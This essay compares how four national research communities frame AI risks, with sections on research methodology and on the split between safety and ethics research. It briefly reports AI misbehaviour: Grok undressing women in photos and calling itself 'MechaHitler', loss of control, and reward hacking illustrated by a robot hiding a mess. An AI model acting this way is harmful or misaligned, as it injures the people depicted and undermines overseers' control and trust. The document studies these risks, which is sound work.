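# How national academic communities differ in which AI risks they take seriously

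## The four research communities and the harms they study

Researchers study different possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) depending on the country they work in. In a common shorthand, English-speaking academics worry about human extinction, Europeans about rights and privacy, Chinese scholars about forbidden content and controllable systems, and Russians about sovereignty. Each of these four research communities consists of the scholars at one country's or region's institutions, together with the journals, conferences and think tanks where they publish. Evidence is needed to determine how accurately the shorthand describes them.

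One episode illustrates the contrast. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok new picture-editing functions, and users of the social network X began using it to undress women and girls in photographs. *Bildbasiert aber unsichtbar* (2026), an essay on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, gives estimates of about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks.

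The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises X on behalf of the whole EU, treated the images as a personal data issue. It is investigating whether the company had a lawful basis for processing pictures of real people and whether it had assessed the impact beforehand, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires. In China, *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (Xin and Wang, 2026) treated the same images as a content safety problem. The two Fudan University researchers argue that deepfakes (realistic fabricated media made with AI) contaminate the online environment until ordinary users begin to trust an invented reality in place of the real one.

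Russian writers had already described deepfakes, though not the Grok images, as a tool of hostile influence. *Iskusstvennyj intellekt i geopolitika* ("Artificial intelligence and geopolitics"), a report from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has a chapter on information-psychological security, a Russian term for protecting a society from hostile influence on what people think and feel, followed by one on deepfakes and political stability. *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (Pashentsev, 2024) extends the idea of psychological security to BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

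*AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026), published in the University of Chicago's student-run Chicago Policy Review, offers a fourth interpretation. It argues that if Musk could not stop Grok from undressing people even after a public backlash, developers have little prospect of controlling systems smarter than humans. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours had drawn a similar lesson earlier, after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", in *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* (2025). It was worried that xAI could fix the fault within 16 hours only by going back to an older version.

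These accounts differ in framing, that is, in what they count as the harm, who suffers it and who should prevent it. But framing already matches country only loosely. Xin and Wang also discuss the rights of the people in the pictures, and they propose legal aid and simpler procedures for victims. Caixin's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators were alarmed by criminals who make such images for profit. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in New York, presented the case as a present harm that calls for international regulation.

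### Families of harm and a common list

Comparing the communities requires a list of harms detailed enough to cover what each one writes about. The most developed is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which contains 1,725 entries extracted from 74 existing classifications of AI risk. The researchers started with an earlier taxonomy of harms from language models, coded the entries against it, and added or changed categories until the entries fitted. The main additions covered failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and races between developers.

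The resulting taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. A second taxonomy sorts the same entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives public access to the whole database.

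Seven types of harm matter most for comparing the four communities. The repository sorts harms into different domains, and one of the seven fits none of them.

| Family of harm | What it covers | Nearest place in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | AI treats people worse because of race, gender or another trait, or exposes or infers personal information without consent | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security |
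| False information | AI produces or spreads untrue claims, and people lose a shared picture of reality | Misinformation; deliberate campaigns come under misuse |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct | Two subdomains of AI system safety: AI pursuing its own goals, and dangerous capabilities |
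| Economic harm | AI destroys jobs, worsens working conditions or lowers the value of human work | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| Concentration of power | A few companies or states gain wealth and control through the most powerful systems | One subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| Threats to sovereignty | A state can no longer govern the information circulating on its territory (information sovereignty), or depends on foreign suppliers for key technology (technological sovereignty) | None |

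"Catastrophic" and "existential" describe the size of a harm, so neither term belongs to a single row of the table. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as a million deaths. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either could come from misuse or from loss of control. Research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, mainly addresses loss of control.

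The border between misuse and loss of control is blurred. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's subdomains, including "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They defined the first as harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and the second as harm that could equally come from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. They acknowledge that an AI helping someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly fits both.

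Researchers also use the same word for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Meanings vary even more between countries. *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko, 2023) treats data protection as a matter of psychological security. A search for "personal data" would return both this article and the Irish inquiry, although the two start from different ideas of what needs protecting.

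The repository's more serious weakness for this comparison is that Slattery and colleagues excluded every document not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. This probably helps explain the empty cell in the table. It also affects content security, the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of AI output. The subdomain on toxic content includes pornography and inflammatory political speech, which a Chinese regulator would recognise, but the subdomain on disinformation and surveillance lists automated censorship as a harm. The same filter could therefore count as a remedy under the first subdomain and a danger under the second. A fair comparison has to record sovereignty and content security separately, alongside the 24 subdomains.

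Even with those additions, a category shows only the topic. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the seven domains to sort English-language news from six countries, so the list works across borders. But the discrimination and toxicity domain included both complaints in right-leaning US outlets that an AI had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and reports in left-leaning ones that mortgage algorithms turned down applicants of colour. Anyone using the repository therefore has to read the items counted in each category as well as the counts.

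### Who belongs to each community

Each work belongs to the community of the institution where the scholar worked at the time of publication, regardless of nationality or language. The Anglophone community covers institutions in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the European community covers those in the EU, Norway and Switzerland. The Chinese and Russian communities cover institutions in China and Russia.

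Anglophone technical work appears largely at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and work on fairness and social effects at smaller ones such as FAccT and AIES. Think tanks and nonprofits also publish a good deal outside journals. European computer scientists go to the same conferences. European lawyers also write for law journals and blogs, often in national languages. For example, the Verfassungsblog essay on Grok is a young woman's account, in German, of how the criminal law failed her when she found dozens of fake nude pictures of herself online. Other European legal work is in English, including the DSA Observatory's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, which examines such images as a form of violence that several EU laws partly cover.

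Chinese engineers publish heavily in English at international conferences, while Chinese policy scholars write mostly in Chinese, in journals and elsewhere. Xin and Wang's article appeared on the state news agency Xinhua's app and on the messaging platform WeChat before their centre posted it in English. In Russia, university journals publish much of the work, and institutes of the foreign ministry and the armed forces also contribute.

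The rule settles most doubtful cases, though imperfectly. British scholars count as Anglophone, although Britain is in Europe. *Collateral Damage*, by the London-based group Privacy International, approached the Grok affair through data protection, much as the Irish regulator did, so it is worth checking whether a finding about "Anglophone" research still holds if British work is counted as European. A Shanghai engineer with a paper at NeurIPS counts as Chinese. The article on personal data by Pashentsev and colleagues appeared in English in a Serbian journal but counts as Russian because its authors worked in Moscow and St Petersburg. A Russian scholar who has moved to a university in Berlin counts as European, even if she still takes part in Russian debates and can now write things she could not have published at home. Joint papers belong to every community in which one of their authors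 works.

### Publication, belief and official position

Scholars' publications, their beliefs and their government's positions are three different things. Publications show which topics scholars worked on and which outlets accepted the results. Researchers learn what scholars believe mainly by asking them, for instance in a survey. Governments set out their official positions in laws, strategies and regulators' decisions.

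The Grok contrast mixed all three. The Irish inquiry is an official act, so it is not direct evidence of what European academics fear. Xin and Wang are university researchers, but a Xinhua institute published their article. The article is therefore good evidence of what a Chinese scholar can say in a state outlet, but weak evidence of which risks either author would rank first in private.

Research can also converge across countries when regulation does not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes an observation by *AI Frontiers* that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had become more like those in the US and the UK, with some of the same methods. Regulation in the three countries had not similarly converged. Someone who compared only official texts could miss this. *Promising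 Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) draws on 44 American and Chinese documents, which are useful to a diplomat looking for an agenda but record stated positions and don't show what laboratory researchers think.

International reports need the same care. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its individual writers or the governments that supported it. Its list of countries and bodies that nominated advisers includes China, the EU and the UK but not the US or Russia. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write the report, so a government's absence from such a list reveals little about that country's scholars. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, because the team narrowed the scope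 to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission is therefore not evidence that researchers had become less concerned about these topics.

### Disciplines within a country

A national label also hides divisions between disciplines, as Russian work on deepfakes shows. A team at HSE University in Moscow, with members from the sociology and economics departments, studies deepfakes as a danger to society (Davydov, Matveeva and Saponova, *Dipfakes as a social threat*). A political scientist at the same university examines political deepfakes as part of how people communicate on the Russian internet (Shomova 2025, *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»*). Researchers at a military academy in St Petersburg cover deepfakes in social-engineering attacks, which trick people instead of breaking software (Kiselev, Bondarenko and Tatarenko 2026, *Transformation of the Cyber Threat Paradigm*).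 Kiselev's group probably shares more working vocabulary with a bank-fraud specialist in Toronto than with Shomova.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one such division in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by vocabulary into "safety", which deals with the control of advanced systems and existential risk, and "ethics", which deals with fairness, accountability and present harms. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. However, about half of these researchers had used both vocabularies and formed a mixed category of their own, so the separation is less complete than that figure suggests. The conferences draw authors from many countries, so the split cannot simply be a matter of nationality.

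News coverage of AI risks can differ widely within one country. Allaham and colleagues found that 36.1% of articles in right-leaning US outlets dealt with discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the highest and lowest of the six countries, Israel at 25.9% and India at 15.5%. Generalizations about whole regions seem no more reliable than those about countries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which compares news from six regions, European and Middle Eastern outlets gave existential threats the most weight, at 9.0%. Academic writing may fit these generalizations more closely than news coverage does.

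Anyone who works with these communities needs answers to four questions. Which harms do scholars in the four communities treat differently, leaving aside the views of regulators and state media? What evidence would establish such a difference, given that much of the writing is in German, Chinese or Russian and some authors cannot publish all they think? Why do the differences exist, and are they national or do they come from the mix of lawyers, engineers and diplomats who do the work in each place? Which differences would prevent a joint research project or an agreement between governments, and which would need only a careful translation of terms?

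## How to measure which AI risks a research community takes seriously

An investigator can infer which AI risks a research community takes seriously from what its scholars publish and what they say in surveys, but mistakes in either method can look like national differences. To compare publications, the investigator chooses a sample of papers, translates the search terms, codes each paper against the same list of risks, and compares the share of papers on each risk across countries. The investigator then surveys the scholars to check the results.

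### Choosing the sample

Suppose the scholars of one country publish 1,000 papers on AI in a year. Of these, 900 appear in national-language journals, and 18 of those (2%) deal with loss of control. The other 100 appear in English-language venues, and 20 of those deal with loss of control. The true share is 38 papers in 1,000, or 3.8%. Someone who searches an English-only index will report 20%, more than five times the true figure.

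An English-only search can misrepresent which risks a country's scholars take seriously, because they choose where to publish partly by topic. If loss of control gets more attention at international machine-learning conferences than in the country's own journals, the English papers will exaggerate concern about it. They will understate concern about any risk that scholars mostly discuss at home, such as a gap in national law. A larger English sample would not correct these errors, because it would still omit the papers in other languages.

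The remedy is to sample both groups and weight each group's result by its size. Suppose the investigator can read only 200 of the 900 national-language papers and finds four on loss of control. The estimate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, which gives the correct 3.8%. Because four papers is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the national-language share runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the overall share could be between about 2.5% and 6.5%. This estimate is imprecise but far better than 20%. The calculation also requires a rough count of all the papers in each group, which national databases such as CNKI for Chinese journals and eLibrary for Russian ones can supply.

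The choice of venue matters even within English-language research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts papers on AI safety and AI ethics at mainstream AI venues and at three specialist ethics venues. Of the safety papers, 97.1% were at the mainstream venues and only 63 were at the ethics venues. Research on racial harm is concentrated in the ethics venues. At the four machine-learning venues that publish most safety research, 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics (less than 1%) focused on race. A sample from only one type of venue would therefore suggest that researchers hardly care about one of the two topics, safety or racial harm.

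The choice of years also affects the result. In 2020, the same count included 318 papers on ethics and 34 on safety. By 2025, there were 1,213 on ethics and 1,282 on safety. Anyone who compared recent American papers with Russian papers from 2020 could easily mistake a change over time for a difference between countries.

The investigator also has to assign joint papers to countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, counts national contributions both by all authors and by first authors only. If a paper's first author works in Beijing and its four co-authors work in Toronto, counting all authors gives Canada four entries and China one, while counting only first authors gives China the whole paper. A third method counts the paper once for each country involved, so Canada and China get one each. Counting all authors favours countries with large research teams, and counting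 only first authors undercounts scholars who mostly join projects led from abroad. Counting once per country avoids both problems, but the national totals add up to more than the number of papers.

### Translating the search terms

The most obvious search term for finding national-language papers, the word for "safety", also causes the most trouble, because some languages use the same word for "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and unintended behaviour, while "security" usually means protection from attackers. Chinese *anquan* (安全) and Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) each cover both. In Russian, for example, *pozharnaya bezopasnost* is fire safety and *informatsionnaya bezopasnost* is information security.

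A Chinese organisation founded shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published at Stanford University, translates its Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The article explains that *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", clearly has that meaning in the context of the international summits, but also appears in the Chinese for "national security" (国家安全) and "cybersecurity" (网络安全). Balancing *anquan* with development is also one of Xi Jinping's core messages. A reader who sees only the English name may expect a close copy of the British or American safety institute and miss the link to this older policy.

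A translator's choice can also change the apparent history of a field. DigiChina notes that CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had come together. The framework looks like an early contribution to that community's work if *anquan* in the title is translated as "safety", but like part of a separate Chinese tradition if it is translated as "security".

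Some translators use both "safety" and "security". *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, does this for a later CAICT report. Both words fit the report, which covers attacks on language models, black-market hacking tools shared on the code-hosting site GitHub, false statements by chatbots and floods of low-quality AI content. It also lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of more capable models. Someone classifying the report by its title alone could put it under misuse, false information or loss of control.

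The invented country shows how large the error can be. Suppose its language has a single word for safety and security. The word appears in 270 of the 900 national-language papers. Most of these are about network attacks and data leaks, but they include 12 of the 18 papers on loss of control. An investigator who translates the word as "AI safety" and counts the matches will report that 30% of the papers deal with AI safety. One who translates it as "security" and discards the matches will find at most six papers on loss of control, or 0.7% of the total. Reading all 270 papers would raise the count to 12, or 1.3%, but would still miss the six that never use the word.

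Narrower terms give better results. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) started with the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and used the texts it turned up to identify further terms, including those for existential risk and alignment. These terms also bring in irrelevant papers, as the table shows.

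| Chinese term | Meaning | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | Artificial general intelligence | Papers about capabilities or industrial plans that do not discuss risk |
| 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*) | Existential risk, literally "survival risk" | Papers on whether companies or other organisations will survive |
| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Alignment | Technical papers on matching data, such as images with captions |
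| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety or security | Papers on network, data or national security |

Russian nouns change their endings by case, so an exact search for *bezopasnost* misses some forms of the word. A search for the stem finds every form, but also every use of the adjective "safe".

A good way to test the search is to ask scholars who work in the language for a list of papers that clearly deal with the risk, then check how many of those papers the search finds. If it finds only two-thirds, as in the invented example, the investigator needs more search terms. The purpose of the search also limits what it can show. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that such concern exists in China but not how common it is.

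### Coding the papers

The next step is to decide which risks each paper addresses. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a ready-made list, but a four-way comparison has to add sovereignty and content security to it. Whichever list the investigator chooses, they have to use it for every community's papers.

Two studies of news coverage by the same research team cannot be directly compared on existential risk because they sort articles by different lists of risks. Both used English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has a category for existential risk. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used the seven MIT domains, which put human extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" along with ordinary unreliability. They placed 20.0% of US articles in that domain, including articles about human extinction from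 some right-leaning outlets and articles about easily broken chatbot guardrails from some left-leaning ones.

Human and machine coders also make mistakes. For *Global Perspectives*, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 descriptions of harm by hand and agreed almost perfectly. They then gave the same descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It found 95% of the 38 descriptions of existential risk, but a quarter of those it put in the category did not belong there, so it counted about 48 cases instead of 38. The model did worst with the 97 statements that described no real harm. It recognised only 5% of these and assigned most of the rest to some risk.

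The instructions to the model contained an error too. As printed in the appendix, they define existential threats as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, accountability and transparency, which is almost word for word the definition of ethical risks. The model still found nearly all the true cases, probably because it relied on the category's name. A wrong definition could cause many more errors for a category with a less familiar name, such as "information-psychological security".

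Poor coding can also remove a risk from the results. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the true cases. It had found 27% of the cases about concentration of power, so they left that category out of the comparison between regions. A reader who saw only the final charts might think the world's newspapers had ignored the subject.

Allaham and colleagues got better results with the MIT domains. On a test set of 300 descriptions, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, with scores for individual domains ranging from 0.76 to 1.00. Both tests used English text, so an investigator comparing four research communities has to repeat the test in each language. If a model recognises nearly every English paper on loss of control but only half the Russian ones, Russian scholars will appear less concerned than they are.

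### Comparing the shares

How common a risk appears depends on what its count is divided by. In *Global Perspectives*, existential risk appears in 7.2% of the articles that report some harm. It makes up 3.5% of the separate harms that the model extracted, because many articles describe several. It appears in about 2.8% of all the AI articles collected, including those that report no harm. All three figures are correct, so if two countries had identical results, a writer could quote 7.2% for one and 2.8% for the other and make them look very different.

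Loss of control could account for a large share of a country's academic papers on AI risk but a tiny share of its papers on AI, if most of its computer scientists never write about risk. Both shares are useful, since the first shows which risks the specialists choose and the second shows how much attention risk receives at all.

Raw counts are less useful than shares of all papers for comparing countries or years, because AI research as a whole is growing. The number of safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share of all accepted papers rose about 13-fold. In a country with fast-growing AI research, the count for almost every risk will go up.

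Statistical tests help separate real differences from chance. Allaham and colleagues tested whether coverage of each of the seven domains varied between their six countries. By the usual 5% standard, it varied for every domain except privacy and security. But the more tests researchers run, the more likely one is to give a positive result by chance. A standard correction for seven tests lowers the threshold to about 0.7%. Four domains still pass easily, but misinformation and human-computer interaction fail.

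Even a large, statistically significant difference between communities can result from the mix of disciplines sampled. If law faculties wrote half of the European papers in a sample and engineers wrote nearly all of the Chinese ones, the two sets would differ even if European and Chinese engineers worried about the same risks. Investigators should therefore record each author's discipline and compare communities within each discipline.

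### Checking against surveys

Publications also depend on funding and on what journals accept, so researchers need to check them against surveys. The most detailed survey so far is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

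The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered from September to November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Together they considered 24 risks, but each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave two sets of estimates, one assuming no new precautions against AI risks and the other assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective ones.

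The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts rated most severe. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
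| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, five remained above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment and inequality, and none fell below 5%. For AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, the estimate fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

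The experts did not agree on which risks to worry about most. Saeri and colleagues asked each of them to choose three from the whole list, and no risk came close to majority support. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Claims that a whole country's experts share one main fear therefore deserve some suspicion.

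The study cannot show how countries differ. It lists a region for 211 of its 272 experts, of whom 43.1% were in North America, 36.0% in Europe and 8.1% (17 people) in Asia. It does not separate China from Japan or India, or British institutions from those in the EU, and it gives no separate figure for Russia. Only 84 of the 272 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, and if Asian experts were as likely to do so as the others, about five of them did. Everyone could answer the question about top concerns, but 17 answers are too few for a precise estimate of a continent's views. If four of the 17 had chosen a particular risk, the 95% confidence interval for the share of Asian experts choosing it would run from about 7% to 50%.

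Saeri and colleagues report no ratings by region, but they have put their data online. If the files record each expert's region, it would be worth comparing the 91 North Americans with the 76 Europeans. The comparison should use the answers from September 2025, before the experts saw what the others thought, because the later rounds were meant to reduce disagreement caused by misunderstanding and may have narrowed regional gaps too. The result would still describe people who chose to take part. Of the 826 experts the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and others put themselves forward. The researchers warn that such volunteers may worry more than other experts.

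Surveys of AI researchers in general have a different weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Researchers who rate loss of control as a low risk may have rejected the arguments for it or may never have encountered them. If those arguments are better known in one country than in another, differences between the countries' survey results will partly reflect what researchers have read. A good questionnaire therefore includes questions about respondents' familiarity with the arguments. The same paper describes the AI Impacts survey of thousands of authors at the NeurIPS conference as the largest of its kind. The survey's results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so quickly since. It also has the same sampling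 problem as the invented example, because it excludes scholars who publish only in national-language journals.

Recent evidence on how AI researchers' views differ by region is thin. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI systems will improve AI at an ever faster rate. Participants who knew Chinese research communities said scepticism about this was widespread there. Several European participants, particularly from Germany and the UK, reported similar doubts, and a PhD student contrasted these with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The paper calls its international comparison speculative because the data are limited.

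There are other reasons to treat the interviews as a lead to investigate rather than a finding. Much of the Chinese evidence is second-hand, and one of the remarks was about companies, which the participant described as interested in applications and profit. Someone can also doubt that AI will improve itself explosively and still worry about its misuse or about losing control of it. The British doubts also don't fit the common view that the English-speaking world is alarmed about AI and Europe is calmer.

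A survey that could settle which AI risks each national community takes seriously would randomly sample both researchers who publish in English and those who publish in their national language. It would need at least a few hundred participants from each community, and anonymity that Chinese and Russian scholars could trust. Independent translators would also need to check the translated questionnaire by translating it back into the original language.

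### News coverage and public opinion

Surveys of researchers are scarce, so writers often use newspapers or opinion polls. Both are weak substitutes, because journalists choose stories that will interest readers and most members of the public have never read a paper on AI risk. Still, the results do not always fit national stereotypes, so they are a useful warning against trusting those stereotypes.

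*Global Perspectives*, published in January 2025, found that existential threats appeared in 9.0% of the European articles that reported harms from AI and in 6.7% of the North American ones, the opposite of how the two communities are usually portrayed. But the team collected only articles in English. Of the 7,081 European articles, 4,846 were British and 1,320 Irish, while Germany and France together supplied 470. Since British scholars belong to the Anglophone community, the figures are closer to a comparison within that community than to a comparison with continental Europe.

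The figures for Asia have the same problem. Nearly half of the 10,413 articles collected came from India, while 549 came from China and 196 from Russia, which the study includes in Asia. All were in English, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese or Russian readers see. Paywalls and missing pages also kept the team from collecting about three-quarters of the articles it had identified worldwide.

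Political leaning may matter as much as geography. Across all regions, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. That gap of 2.3 percentage points is the same size as the one between Europe and North America. Regions could therefore differ because of their mix of newspapers, even if national concerns were the same. This study does not support the idea that Americans write more about extinction than Europeans, but it does not establish the opposite either.

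Allaham and colleagues covered fewer countries (the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa). They identified 12,385 articles reporting harms, again all in English. Misuse appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 38.0% of the British ones but only 31.1% of the American ones, the lowest of the six. Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. Coverage of privacy and security did not differ significantly between the countries. The study leaves out the EU, China and Russia, so it cannot test the contrasts between the four research communities, but it does show that three Anglophone countries can differ noticeably.

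Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) studied public opinion in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, comparing 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. They recruited participants through their own contacts and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. One Chinese graduate student sent it to friends, colleagues and family. Half of the Germans were 25 or younger, and most participants in both groups had a university degree. The study sampled the public, not AI researchers, and its participants do not represent the population of either country.

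Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the German participants saw more risk than the Chinese participants (18.4 against 3.5) and less benefit (7.1 against 21.5). Overall, the German participants judged the scenarios slightly negatively (−11.9), while the Chinese participants judged them positively (19.7).

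Brauner and colleagues also calculated how strongly perceived risk and benefit were related to people's overall judgement. In the Chinese group the two mattered about equally, while in the German group benefit mattered about twice as much as risk. So the Germans saw more danger, but it counted for less in their overall judgement. This complicates the image of cautious Germans and optimistic Chinese, which the earlier result seems to confirm.

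The answers on single statements are much less reliable than these averages. Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 11 German and 13 Chinese participants rated each one. Every Chinese participant who rated the misuse of AI by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score, but that was only about a dozen people, some of whom knew one another.

### A checklist for claims that "country X cares about Y"

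- Does the evidence come from scholars, journalists, the public or the government?
- Where do the people in the sample work? "Europe" may mostly mean Britain, and "Asia" may include Russia.
- Did the investigators look at work in the national language, and did they weight it by how much of it there is?
- Which words did they search for in the original language, and what else do those words mean?
- What does the category for Y contain, and did anyone check the coding in each language?
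- Is the figure a share of all AI papers, of papers about risk, or of separate mentions?
- How many people or papers from country X does the figure describe?
- Is the gap between countries bigger than the gaps between disciplines, political camps or years within one country?

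## Reading English-language research: catastrophic risk and present harms

Anglophone research on the dangers of AI comes from at least two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers study working conditions, surveillance and the power of large companies as well as fairness. Human extinction is the best-known theme of AI safety and has become shorthand for what English-speaking academics worry about, but it is rare even in AI safety conference papers.

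### Two traditions

The safety community formed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of an AI that has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people might be unable to correct a system much more intelligent than themselves, so they would have to get its goals right before building it.

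*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into an engineering agenda, as Roytburg and Miller describe. One of its five problems was "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of removing it. The community's central argument is that companies are building increasingly capable systems without a reliable way to control them, and that some mistakes could be impossible to undo.

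The ethics community began by studying systems already in use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, extended the criticism to large language models. It warned of their environmental harm, of prejudice in their training data, and of fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. This community attributes AI harms to choices by companies and governments, and argues that they most affect people with little power. Its remedies include audits, regulation and a say for the people affected.

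Safety researchers publish on company websites and on forums such as LessWrong, as well as at conferences. Ethics researchers have specialist conferences, but *Whose Safety?* found that 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at mainstream ones. The largest philanthropic funder of safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Ethics research draws more on universities, public grants and general-purpose foundations. For example, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. Companies also fund ethics research. In 2019, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised up to $10 million for work on fairness.

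### The argument about distraction

The two communities clashed publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the "real and present" harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. In a passage quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the authors support some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them.

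One of the authors, Margaret Mitchell, also says in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others as signatories. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no policy, so people with different views could sign it. It is good evidence that prominent researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but not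 that they ranked it above every other harm or that most of their colleagues agreed.

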